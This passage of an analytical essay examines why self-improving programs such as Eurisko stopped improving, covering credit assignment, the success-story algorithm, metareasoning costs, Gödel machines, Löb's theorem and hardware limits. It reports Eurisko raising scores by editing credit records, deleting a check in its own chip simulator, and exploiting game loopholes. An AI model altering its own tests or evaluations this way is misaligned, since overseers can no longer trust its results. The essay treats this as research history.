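This was a retreat from his original design, in which rules about rules needed no special treatment and the program could change any part of itself. It also limited open-ended self-improvement, because a fixed core prevents a program from improving the standards in it as well as from corrupting them. If a new field needs new standards, a person has to supply them.

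A second fault came from an experiment that Lenat called "daring but ill-advised". Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem. Lenat put the early deletion down to luck. If Eurisko had worked through 100 machine-made heuristics in random order, it would on average have deleted about half of the others before reaching this one.

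That heuristic may have been right about most machine-made rules, since many of them were useless. Its error was to treat them all alike, which would have destroyed the few good ones too. Protecting the scoring code would not necessarily have stopped it, because Eurisko routinely deleted poor rules.

### Credit for late and combined effects

Even with accurate records, Eurisko often had trouble identifying which change had caused a result. The heuristic H12 was a fairly easy case. Eurisko had loosened its quick test from AND to OR, and simple counts of how often each test succeeded showed that the change had failed.

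It was harder to decide what to learn from the failure. Lenat describes three of the rules that Eurisko wrote in response:

- Never replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.
- Never generalize a heuristic's quick test.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

A single failure is equally consistent with all three rules, although the second and third would also prohibit many harmless changes. Eurisko followed each rule only some of the time, which was a sensible precaution because a program that always follows a prohibition can't test what it would gain by ignoring it. Eurisko eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

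Eurisko could also learn a good rule for the wrong reason. The main problem with energy guns was that armour could stop them. Eurisko instead found that they could not hit anything at long range, and derived the rule that a ship should not carry many weapons that are useless at one of the ranges. Lenat thought the rule was good advice anyway.

Some changes are valuable only in combination with others, or only against a particular opponent. Eurisko's fleet included a ship with no armour, very slow engines and one enormous weapon that was easy to aim. Normal warships would have destroyed it quickly. Its only purpose was to hit the kind of tiny, agile ship that Eurisko had found almost impossible to hit, in case an opponent brought one. No opponent did, so a rating based on average results would have eliminated the slow ship, although it was a reasonable precaution.

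Eurisko undervalued at least one good idea when it first found it. Small fighters normally travelled to battle on a carrier, but Eurisko generated a design that gave each fighter just enough equipment to get there by itself, which the fighter would then jettison. The tactic was very powerful under the tournament rules, and Lenat later added heuristics that he believed would have rated it highly. This error is the opposite of the one with H59, and a program that rejects its best ideas can stall even if it never accepts a bad one.

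Evaluation worked best when two rules did the same job and differed in a way Eurisko could measure. One heuristic, R26, created new concepts by moving unusually interesting values from one slot to another. It tended to create a lot of work. When Eurisko applied R26 to R26, it produced a version that first checked whether there was plenty of processor time. The new version was more useful, and the Worth ratings correctly reflected the improvement. Its Worth rose while the original's fell, until Eurisko archived the original.

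### Fields with a simulator or an expert

Lenat concluded that a discovery program must be able to carry out experiments, either directly or in simulation. The study of life on other planets, for example, was almost unexplored and so full of possible discoveries, but he considered it unsuitable because a program could not test its ideas. Molecular genetics had a similar problem at the time, because a program that proposed an experiment would have to wait for a person to carry it out and report the results. Lenat thought consulting a human expert could sometimes replace experiments, but would never work quite as well as having the field represented inside the machine.

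Eurisko's results fit this requirement only in part.

| Field | Main source of verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet design | Simulated battles | Winning fleets and useful design rules |
| Chip design | Calculated device behaviour and an expert, James Gibbons | New devices and a few useful heuristics |
| Simulated evolution | Survival of the simulated animals | Much faster progress than with random mutation |
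| Mathematics | Calculated examples and rules about interestingness | Many interesting concepts, but no powerful heuristic about sets or numbers |
| Lisp programming | Errors and running times | A few improvements and many bugs |

Lenat named fleet design and chip design as the two fields in which Eurisko had found both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics. Both fields had good ways to evaluate designs, but they were also largely unexplored and offered an enormous number of possible designs. Comparing them with Eurisko's other fields therefore does not show how much of its success came from better evaluation and how much from easier discoveries.

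Eurisko's work on Lisp programming is evidence against giving unreliable evaluation too much weight. A crash clearly shows that a program has failed, and Eurisko did learn from some of its errors, but this did not help much because so few of its random edits were useful. A reliable test can reject bad proposals, but the system still needs a way to generate good ones. Eurisko also never became very good at Go, although every game has a clear result.

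A simulator also limits what a program can discover. Lenat's example was a program that studies physics with a simulator based on Newton's laws. It might rediscover those laws, or Joseph-Louis Lagrange's equivalent formulation, but it could never find Einstein's theory of relativity, because its simulated world would not behave as that theory predicts. The program can find only consequences of what its builders put in, although these may include some that the builders had not noticed.

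In Traveller, these consequences included loopholes, and the winning fleets exploited several. One design called for a damaged ship to fire on itself and sink so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. Lenat didn't regard such results as failures, because his goal was to win the tournament. The simulation reliably measured success in the game, but it was a poor measure of naval design, and Lenat acknowledged that little of what Eurisko had found might apply to real ships.

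In chip design, Eurisko introduced an error into its own test. It deleted the code that checked whether a region's neighbours on a grid existed, so a cell on the right edge counted a cell on the left edge as its neighbour. It then produced a remarkably small design for a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. People discovered the error when they examined the design. The circuit could not work on a flat chip, although Lenat noted that it would work on a Möbius strip, a band joined end to end with a half twist. So even a simulator is a grounded evaluation signal only if the program cannot alter it.

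### The success-story algorithm

In the 1990s, researchers at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, developed a way to evaluate self-modifications by their long-term results. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that receives rewards from its environment and saves the old version of whatever it changes. At certain times, the algorithm calculates the reward per unit of time since the latest change. It keeps the change only if this rate is higher than the rate since the change before it, or since the start if there was no earlier change. Otherwise it restores the old version and tests the previous change in the same way.

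If *R*(*t*) is the total reward up to time *t*, and the surviving changes took place at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, then after each check

*R*(*t*)/*t* < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁)]/(*t* − *t*₁) < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₂)]/(*t* − *t*₂) < …

Suppose a learner earns rewards of 10, 20 and 15 in three successive periods of 100 steps, and changes itself at steps 100 and 200. At step 200, its reward per step is 20/100, or 0.20, since the first change and 30/200, or 0.15, since the start, so the algorithm keeps the first change. At step 300, its reward per step is 15/100, or 0.15, since the second change and 35/200, or 0.175, since the first, so the algorithm undoes the second change. It keeps the first because 0.175 is higher than the overall rate of 45/300, or 0.15.

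The reward counted since an early change includes reward earned through later changes. An early change can therefore survive because it made later learning more effective, even if it brought little reward at first. Time spent on learning and testing also counts, so a change that needs too much computation lowers the reward rate.

But the result can depend on when the algorithm checks. If it had waited until step 400, and the learner had earned 30 in the fourth period, the reward rate would have been 0.225 since the second change and about 0.217 since the first, so the algorithm would have kept the second change. It can also keep a harmful change because a good one follows. If the rewards had been 10, 5 and 30, with no check until step 300, it would have kept both changes, although the reward halved after the first. The first change might have made the second possible, but there is no way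 to tell from a single history.

Schmidhuber and his colleagues tested the algorithm on a learner that searched for programs to reach seven goals in a maze, each farther away than the last. The learner gave more running time to more probable programs, and after each success it raised the probability of the instructions that had worked. With the best settings for each version, the learner needed about 1.82 million steps in total without the algorithm and 873,000 with it. The algorithm kept 63 changes, while the version without it ended with 996 changes.

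The benefit was clearest after the fifth goal. The learner favored the shortest program for that goal so strongly that it was slow to find a program for the sixth. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some of the earlier changes. This made a useful instruction more probable again, and the learner found the sixth goal sooner.

In another experiment, the instructions that changed the learner's probabilities were part of the same program as those that did the task, so the learner could also change how it changed itself. It had to learn a series of formulas, from *x* + *y* up to (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸. It learned the last one after about 100 million trials, while random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. The learner modified itself about 500,000 times, but only about 200 of these changes survived to the end. It made such changes much more often early on than when there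 was little left to learn. However, the experiment did not test the same learner without the algorithm, and the experimenters had also helped the learner by arranging the formulas in order of difficulty.

In a third experiment, two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other before either could reach a goal. After 130,000 trials, the average trial took one-sixtieth as long as at the beginning. All these results show a learner improving at tasks people had chosen, but none shows it continuing to improve after those tasks ran out.

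Schmidhuber and colleagues do not claim that their algorithm will always increase reward or find the best strategy, and they do not estimate how fast it will improve a learner. The algorithm evaluates each change from a single history, so it may undo a good change if the task becomes harder soon afterwards. A learner in the formula experiment could also delay its next evaluation for a time. But it could not rewrite its reward, the clock or the code that undid changes, so it could not have raised its score as H59 did, by editing a record of what deserved credit.

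The algorithm could have helped Eurisko most in fields such as Traveller, where battles won per hour of processor time would have been a usable reward. Mathematics had no obvious equivalent. Schmidhuber and his colleagues point out that Lenat's approach sometimes needed a person to define which concepts were interesting, and their algorithm does not remove that need. A proof checker could verify a theorem, but a program rewarded for each true theorem could collect unlimited reward by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on.

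## The explanation from the cost of reasoning about reasoning

Testing a change takes time that a program could spend on its task or on other changes. The program therefore has to decide which tests are worth running, and deciding takes time too. If it also deliberates about how long to spend on that decision, it faces the same problem with that deliberation, and this metalevel regress has no natural end.

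### The value of a computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in a 1991 book on limited rationality, treated each computation as an action with a price:

value of a computation = expected value of the action chosen after it − value of the action chosen now − cost of the time it takes.

According to Yaxin Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), a summary of a book chapter, a computation is not worth running if the time it takes outweighs its benefit or if it cannot change the program's choice of action.

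Suppose the best action a program knows is worth 10, and a computation that uses resources worth 0.5 has a 20 per cent chance of finding one worth 14. The expected value after the computation is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 10, or 10.8, so the net gain is 0.3. But if deciding whether to run the computation uses resources worth another 0.4, the result is 0.1 worse than acting at once. The best option is to run the computation without deliberating, which keeps the gain of 0.3.

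Even perfect prediction would not help if each prediction used 0.4. A program that could predict whether the computation would succeed would run it only one time in five, for an average gain of 0.2 × (4 − 0.5), or 0.7. Subtracting the 0.4 leaves 0.3, the same as running the computation every time.

Metareasoning, or reasoning about what to compute, is more useful when it guides a longer piece of work. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies how to divide limited resources between metareasoning and carrying out a solution. Suppose a program has 100 seconds and does one unit of work a second, and every 20 seconds of planning raises its speed by one unit a second. If it plans for 40 seconds, it works for the other 60 at three units a second and completes 180 units, compared with 100 if it doesn't plan. If it plans for 80 seconds, it works for only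 20 at five units a second and completes 100. Forty seconds is the best choice, but the program can work that out only if it knows how planning affects its speed, and learning this uses some of the same 100 seconds.

### The tower of interpreters in 3-Lisp

Giving a program access to its own reasoning need not take much computation if the program seldom uses it. Brian Cantwell Smith's language 3-Lisp is the clearest demonstration. *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982) required a running program to be able to obtain a full description of its own state, change that description and continue from the changed state. The procedures that did this had to be open to the same inspection, to any depth.

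Meeting this requirement seems to take infinitely many programs. An interpreter is a program that runs another program. As Wand and Friedman explain in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, an interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs every 3-Lisp program. That interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, so another copy must run it, and so on up an infinite tower.

A programmer can write a procedure that runs one level up, as part of the interpreter. It receives the expression the interpreter was about to process, the current values of the variables, and the continuation, which is what the interpreter was going to do with the result. With these, the programmer needs only a few lines of code to add a command that stops a computation early and returns an answer immediately.

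Des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, showed how a finite computer can run the tower. The user's program is level 0, its interpreter is level 1, and nearly all the levels above only process the interpreter's standard code. He called these levels "boring", and an ordinary Lisp implementation can replace them all. A typical program needs only level 1, but one that adds its own code to its interpreter also needs level 2.

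The simplest implementation assumes that one level is enough, and restarts the whole computation with an extra level if it needs more. This is too slow to be practical, so des Rivières went on to a faster method that shifts between levels. A program that reflects on itself to infinite depth will never finish. The same is true of an ordinary procedure that calls itself forever, and programmers do not regard that as a flaw in the language. In *Reification without Evaluation*, Bawden argued that building a tower of these levels is easier than most people think.

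3-Lisp gave programs access to their interpreter, except for a few matters such as error handling and memory management. But it had no account of which changes would be improvements, and Smith's experience suggests why such an account is hard to add. He had a working version within a few weeks in 1981, then spent the rest of the year explaining in English why he had designed it that way, which he estimated took ten times as much work. He concluded that the principles that make a program coherent often appear nowhere in its code. A program that reads its own code can therefore learn what each part does without learning why its author chose it over the alternatives.

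### Rules applied to rules in Eurisko

In 1980 Lenat acknowledged that it was a "nontrivial assumption" that one control loop could manage both work on a task and the improvement of the rules for doing it. Running Eurisko later revealed a reason to treat the two differently. The program defined a category for rules that can sometimes operate on other rules, mainly on aesthetic grounds. It kept the category because it had detected that such rules usually took much longer to run on rules than on concepts from a task. Lenat described this as unfortunate for his philosophy, which held that the distinction was unnecessary.

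He attributed this to the dozen concepts that testing a rule may require, and the same multiplication applies at each higher level. If a concept takes a minute to test, a rule takes 12 minutes, a rule for improving rules takes 2.4 hours, and a rule for improving those takes nearly 29 hours. The first Traveller fleet took 1,300 hours of processor time, which would be enough for 6,500 tests of ordinary rules but only about 45 at the highest of these levels.

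This estimate is pessimistic, because one concept can provide evidence about several rules. A good rule may also improve thousands of later concepts, which would justify testing it many times. Lenat expected the top-level rules, which define the main loop, to change "very slowly", so the effort of each change would be spread over a long period of use.

Eurisko also had ways to keep its deliberation short. Before starting a task, it reconsidered the reasons for only that task, because the priority of a waiting task almost never rose. If the task's priority fell below that of the next one, Eurisko put it back on the agenda and considered the next. When only a few rules seemed relevant, it didn't sort them. For a vitally important task, it could skip the checks on whether there was enough time. These shortcuts were themselves heuristics, but Eurisko generally followed them without deliberating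 about whether to do so. Lenat does not appear to have reported how much processor time Eurisko used to choose tasks and rules.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had helped develop the success-story algorithm, later proposed a machine that would settle every level of the question with a single proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code, its knowledge of its environment, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things go. One part of the program works on its task. Another part searches for new code and a proof that switching to it now would bring higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged. When the search succeeds, the machine runs the new code, which can rewrite nearly everything, including the part that searches for proofs.

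The machine compares the rewrite with carrying on unchanged, which includes continuing the search and perhaps finding something better. If a rewrite would bring 100 units of utility, but further search would bring 115 after allowing for the delay, the required theorem is false, and the machine cannot prove it from consistent axioms.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows directly. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher expected utility than waiting for its search to produce another. The machine's proof in favor of a rewrite must also account for its effect on all later rewrites, so Schmidhuber describes the metalevels as collapsing into one. But the theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, and it holds only relative to the initial axioms and search method that people gave the machine.

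That first search could take an extremely long time. Schmidhuber's version tries out programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks as the program gets longer. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 12 instructions gets about one part in 10¹² of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to produce the proof, the search takes roughly 10¹⁵ steps, or 12 days at a billion steps a second. For a program of 20 instructions, it takes more than 3 million years. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in a limited sense, because this slowdown factor does not grow with the difficulty of the task. The machine could replace its search with a faster one, but it would need a proof first.

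Some proofs would be short. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine begins with a long, unrewarded preparation phase in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. A short argument shows that it should stop preparing and press the lever. In another, a rewrite would double the speed of part of the proof search and take almost no time to carry out, so the machine would not need to calculate the rewrite's exact benefit.

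The machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber thought this was no cause for worry, because people cannot do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt a new method because it worked in trials, and most of Eurisko's useful rules were supported only in that way. If the axioms are right, requiring proof reduces the chance of accepting a bad change almost to zero, but it also greatly reduces the chance of accepting a good one. Some later systems therefore replace the proof with tests.

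### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty that arises even if searching for proofs takes no computation. Suppose a machine is designing a successor that uses the same axioms. The machine could try to reason that the successor will act only when it has proved an action good, that whatever these axioms prove is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be good.

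The problem with the middle step is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. The machine therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves in the future will be true. If it could prove "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1.

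Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that simply adding an axiom of self-trust can make a machine fail at its goal. In their example, the machine's only goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. The machine reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or prove that the button will still get pressed later, so waiting seems safe. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them presses the button.

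One partial solution uses a series of axiom systems, each of which can prove that the next one down is trustworthy. A machine that starts seven levels above the bottom can justify only seven rewrites. A better solution uses an infinite series in which each system can prove that the next is trustworthy, but only about claims that some checkable condition holds at every step. This allows unlimited rewrites in a simplified model that Fallenstein and Soares devised.

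It did not solve the problem for the Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on without it. If the machine's axioms were inconsistent, it could later prove anything, and might by chance prove that it should adopt the best possible policy. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, so it cannot rule out this possibility and therefore cannot show that carrying on would be worse. The argument does not seem to apply to Schmidhuber's lever, because pressing it already earns the maximum reward and any delay loses some, but few useful rewrites are so obviously impossible to improve on.

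### Later results on self-trust

Some proposed ways around the obstacle restrict what a machine can change or what it knows about itself. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) suggested letting a second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean prohibiting it from rewriting certain parts of its code, as Lenat eventually did in Eurisko. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs but do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in their logic, but this does not help them find good rewrites.

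Other researchers replace proof with probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for such reasoning. The paper studies agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. It proves that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it expects its future decisions to be good enough without modification.

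The assumptions are strong. In Demski and colleagues' most realistic result, a modification can change only one future decision, and the agent must be able to estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice was. They compare the second requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a note extending the result, allows for errors in these estimates. It finds that the errors carry over to the conclusion without growing, so an agent whose estimates improve with experience could come to trust itself more.

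Such results give conditions under which an agent would keep its way of making decisions, which matters to anyone who wants a safe system to stay safe. They do not explain how an agent with a poor method could find a better one. Probabilistic reasoning is also not a complete remedy, since Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system still failed by never pressing the button.

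Löb's theorem cannot explain why the symbolic programs stopped improving, because none of them had to prove that its successor's reasoning was sound before changing itself. Eurisko accepted changes on much weaker evidence, and many of those changes were bad.

### How programs stop the regress

A program can stop deliberating after a fixed number of levels and follow a simple rule. Russell and Wefald's approach estimates the value of one computation at a time, as if the program would act immediately afterwards. This makes metareasoning practical but can undervalue projects that take several steps. Suppose two computations each take time worth 0.5, and running both gives a 50 per cent chance of finding an action worth 14 instead of 10. Running both gains 1 on average. But if neither can change the decision alone, the program estimates that running the first would lose 0.5, so it stops. Changes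 to a program's own methods often pay off only after several steps, so this shortcut is biased against them.

A program can also work out in advance what to do in a given kind of situation and store the answer. Furcy (1999), summarising *Do the right thing*, notes that Russell and Wefald emphasised this kind of compilation. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* similarly proposes preparing for decisions under time pressure by analysing past problem solving offline, with more weight on the problems that are expected to come up.

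In the example at the start of this section, deciding whether to run a computation caused a loss of 0.4. If the program makes that decision once and uses the answer 100 times, the loss falls to 0.004 per use, and nearly all of the 0.3 gain remains. Using the answer twice is enough to do better than acting at once. The stored answer still takes time to match, as PRODIGY's control rules do, and it may become wrong when the program changes. A program that rewrites itself often will use each answer fewer times.

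Russell's idea of bounded optimality avoids the regress by judging the whole program instead of each decision. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. It can meet this standard without reasoning about its own reasoning. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further and treats the agent as part of its environment, which runs it, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. Both approaches define a good program, but someone or something still has to find one, and a self-improving program would have to do much of that search itself.

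The regress therefore adds computation to self-improvement but does not block it. People also cannot justify every decision about how to think, yet they have improved their scientific methods over centuries. The added computation can still be enough to stop a program whose changes bring small gains, and it rises steeply with the number of levels if each test at one level requires a dozen at the level below. This probably slowed Eurisko's work on its own heuristics. But more time to deliberate would not have given it the understanding of programming that it needed to rewrite its control loop.

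## Too little computing power or the wrong design

Eurisko needed hours to test a rule for improving other rules, partly because its computer was slow. On a faster machine, it might have found enough good changes to keep improving, or it might have run out of useful changes sooner.

### The case for computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought AI researchers had spent thirty years with far too little hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while a typical AI program still ran at about one MIPS (a million instructions a second). The first AI laboratories had some of the largest computers of their day. Later, more groups shared tighter budgets and bought cheaper machines.

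To compare this with the brain, he started with the retina, which detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS. This estimate is crude, but even if it is a thousand times too high, AI programs had a tiny fraction of the power they needed.

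Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily for forty years, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining 200 million positions a second. Moravec attributed this progress to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. Faster hardware also helped EQP, a symbolic theorem prover. In 1996 it proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken almost five years at one MIPS.

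Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher's computer hardly changes over a typical project, so building in human knowledge looks like the better choice. The scientist Michael Nielsen notes that the winning methods Sutton meant were search and learning. On this view, Cyc relied on the wrong source of progress, built-in human knowledge, while AM and Eurisko used search but had hardly any computation.

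The way AM stopped can support the view that these systems had too little computing power. AM stopped when only low-priority tasks were left, but a program with more computing power could try tasks it would otherwise have skipped. Shen's brute-force search found much of the same arithmetic as AM without using AM's heuristics.

### How much computation Eurisko had

Each of Eurisko's simulated battles took between 2 and 30 minutes, so the program could have run between 2,600 and 39,000 of them in 1,300 hours if it had done nothing else. Johnson's figure of about 10,000 battles implies an average of just under 8 minutes each.

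The computer was a Xerox 1100, nicknamed the Dolphin. According to *Characteristics of the Xerox 1100 Machines*, it took 180 nanoseconds to carry out a microinstruction, the smallest step of its processor. That is about 5.6 million microinstructions a second, or at most 2.6 × 10¹³ in 1,300 hours. A modern processor core running at 4 billion cycles a second, with one step per cycle, would carry out that many steps in 1.8 hours. The actual difference is larger, because one modern instruction often does the work of several microinstructions.

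Timings of whole programs are a better guide. According to the Medley Interlisp project's *2021 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* (2021), a $40 Raspberry Pi completes Lisp tasks 250 to 1,000 times faster than the Dorado, Xerox's $90,000 Lisp machine. In a message archived in the same file as Xerox PARC's *Dolphin Interlisp KL-ONE benchmark* (1981), Doug Appelt of the research institute SRI reported that a program that processed English used about 142 seconds of processor time on a Dorado and 672 on an 1100, a ratio of 4.7. The Pi is therefore roughly 1,200 to 4,700 times as fast as Eurisko's 1100, and could do the 1,300 hours of work in 17 to 66 minutes.

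These figures are rough. VanBuer (1984) rated the Dorado at 5 to 10 times the speed of the 1100, but warned that no benchmark is really fair to machines with such different strengths. His higher ratio would cut the shortest time to about 8 minutes. For programs in another language, Smalltalk, *Dorados* rates an older four-core desktop processor as equal to about 1,300 Dorados, close to the Medley project's upper figure. If the Pi ran for the full 1,300 hours, it could simulate 12 to 47 million battles instead of 10,000.

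AM's computer had little memory as well as little speed. It had 256k words of main memory, of which the Lisp system occupied 140k, according to the thesis specifications white-flame quotes in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*.

Eurisko spent about ten times as many hours on circuits as on fleets. One circuit in 500 was interesting. Lenat considered a rate of one in a billion too low for automation "in the 1980s", and at that rate each discovery would have required two million times as many candidates. Between 425 and 1,700 Raspberry Pis, costing $17,000 to $68,000, could test a billion candidates in the time one Xerox 1100 took to test 500, so a small laboratory could now afford a search that Lenat ruled out.

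### The case that the design was wrong

Lenat and Feigenbaum said that processor time was not Eurisko's ultimate limit. Their view deserves weight because Lenat had inspected the program's output nearly every day. But they did not describe running Eurisko on a much faster machine. They also gave its total as "several thousand" hours, while Lenat's 1983 figures for fleets, circuits and mathematics add up to more than 14,000.

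They argued against relying on hardware because the time a task takes often grows exponentially with its size. A faster computer reduces that time by a constant factor, while knowledge may reduce the exponent. A Traveller ship has about 50 parameters, so with ten values for each there are 10⁵⁰ possible designs. If one computer can try every combination of some of these parameters, a computer 4,700 times as fast can cover fewer than four more parameters in the same time. The game's designers had also used a computer. Their linear programming model convinced them that a fleet of about 20 enormous ships was best, and faster hardware would have given them the same answer sooner.

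Lenat and Feigenbaum made an exception for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess. A large enough constant speed-up could suffice for these tasks, as Deep Blue showed ten years later. Open-ended self-improvement has no fixed target, so a program that gets a constant speed-up still has harder discoveries to make.

How much the speed-up helps depends on how quickly the hit rate falls. Suppose a program needs 500 trials to find its first useful change, and each later change takes ten times as many trials as the one before. With 10,000 trials it makes two useful changes. With 47 million it makes five, because the sixth alone would take 50 million. If the hit rate had stayed at one in 500, the larger budget would have raised the total from 20 to 94,000. AM's hit rate did fall, but nobody measured how the decline would have continued.

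In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's choice of examples. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought those fields needed fast computers, and had instead chosen fields in which they thought programs lacked knowledge. The success of faster machines in chess, vision and speech is therefore weak evidence that they would help in the other fields.

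Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers. In a simple model, he cut the number of researchers from 1,000 to 10 and spent the savings on hardware. Enough computing power for human-level AI then arrived in year 14 instead of year 20, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. His argument was stronger for perception than for the kind of work AM and Eurisko did. In *ripples and puddles*, he acknowledged that believing existing hardware was sufficient "can seem plausible for reasoning", though he thought it preposterous for sensing.

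### What happened on faster machines

Cyc ran on increasingly fast hardware for four decades without learning to extend itself. This is evidence that faster hardware cannot make every design work, but it hardly tests Sutton's argument, because people entered Cyc's knowledge by hand and faster processors do not speed up that work.

Genetic programming is a closer comparison with AM. It keeps a population of small programs, swaps pieces between the more successful ones and tests the offspring. John Koza, who did much to develop the method at Stanford, started on a Lisp machine in 1987. By 2002 he was using a cluster of 1,000 Pentium processors, which he rated at about 13,900 times the speed of the first machine. By his account, the results went from toy problems to circuits that matched patented inventions, and then to new designs worth patenting. He also improved the method over those years,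 so the progress wasn't all due to hardware. Still, the operators that swapped pieces of code used no more knowledge of circuits than AM's operators used of mathematics, and their results kept improving as faster computers made more trials practical.

Google researchers took the idea further in 2020 with AutoML-Zero, a search for machine-learning algorithms. Esteban Real and his colleagues started it with empty programs and basic mathematical operations, such as adding vectors or multiplying matrices. Random edits and selection led to linear models, and then to small neural networks that learned by correcting their errors. The search also found several refinements that researchers already used. The team estimated that good algorithms for even trivial tasks could be as rare as one in 10¹² candidates, a thousandth of the rate Lenat had thought hopeless.

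AutoML-Zero needed to test fewer than 10¹² candidates for each success because its search could build on partly working algorithms, which scored better than useless ones. It could also test thousands of candidates a second on one processor core, while Eurisko needed minutes for one battle. Both advantages depend on a test that takes little computing time and distinguishes partly working candidates from useless ones.

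These results are good evidence that blind operators can achieve much more with modern hardware than they did in the 1980s, but weak evidence that Eurisko would have kept improving itself. Koza's runs generally began with new random programs, so one run did not make the next better at searching. AutoML-Zero discovered learning algorithms but did not use them to improve its own search. People also chose the basic operations, the tasks and the measure of success.

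The most direct evidence would come from a long run of the recovered Eurisko, but nobody appears to have published one. On faster hardware, the program would also have to wait for Lenat or do without most of his corrections, because a Raspberry Pi would need only 9 to 37 seconds for the 12 hours of work that Eurisko did between his inspections.

### Better proposals need computation too

A search can succeed by testing more candidates or by proposing better ones. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs, needed thousands of proposals, while its predecessor FunSearch used millions. Eurisko's thousands of battles were therefore not obviously too few, but its proposals were much worse than AlphaEvolve's.

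But a language model needs a lot of computation to make a proposal. Suppose it performs 200 billion operations for each token, or piece of a word, and writes 5,000 tokens. One proposal then takes 10¹⁵ operations, about 40 times the upper limit for all of Eurisko's work on fleets. Even at one operation per microinstruction, a Xerox 1100 would need almost six years to produce it. If the model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, it would fill the memory of 50,000 such computers.

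Training takes far more computation. Outside researchers have estimated that training the leading models of 2023 took roughly 10²⁵ operations, which would take an 1100 about 57 billion years. So Lenat could have been right that Eurisko needed far more knowledge, and Moravec could also have been right that nobody had enough computing power. Learning representations from data was the better design, but nobody in 1981 could have trained such a system at the necessary scale.

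Moravec had seen a small version of this shift in programs that read printed text. On 10-MIPS computers, the good ones relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, some programs learned unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best learned everything about letters from examples. Faster computers had changed which design was best, so researchers who compared designs on slower ones could easily have chosen the wrong one.

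This combined explanation fits the record better than either computing power or design alone, but it is easy to construct in hindsight. Computing power was also not the only thing missing, since language models learn from an enormous amount of digital text, most of which did not exist in 1981. The explanation also does not show that language models can improve themselves without limit. It explains why their proposals are better, but a system still has to identify the good ones and use them to produce the next.

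### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could compare Eurisko's original operators, run with modern computing power, with a modern language model limited to the computing power Eurisko had. They would need a fleet-design game with new rules, because the language model's training data may describe Eurisko's fleets from 1981 and 1982. Both programs would start with the same fleet and use the same simulator, and nobody would edit their results.

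| Source of proposals | 10,000 battles | 10 million battles |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's operators and heuristics | A repeat of the original conditions, without Lenat's corrections | Fleets should keep improving if computing power was the limit, and level off early if the design was |
| A current language model | Should beat Eurisko's 10-million-battle fleets if the quality of proposals matters most | Shows how much a good proposer gains from more trials |

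A third program should alter fleets at random and keep the winners, a comparison Lenat never made. Each program would need several runs, because one lucky discovery could decide a single contest.

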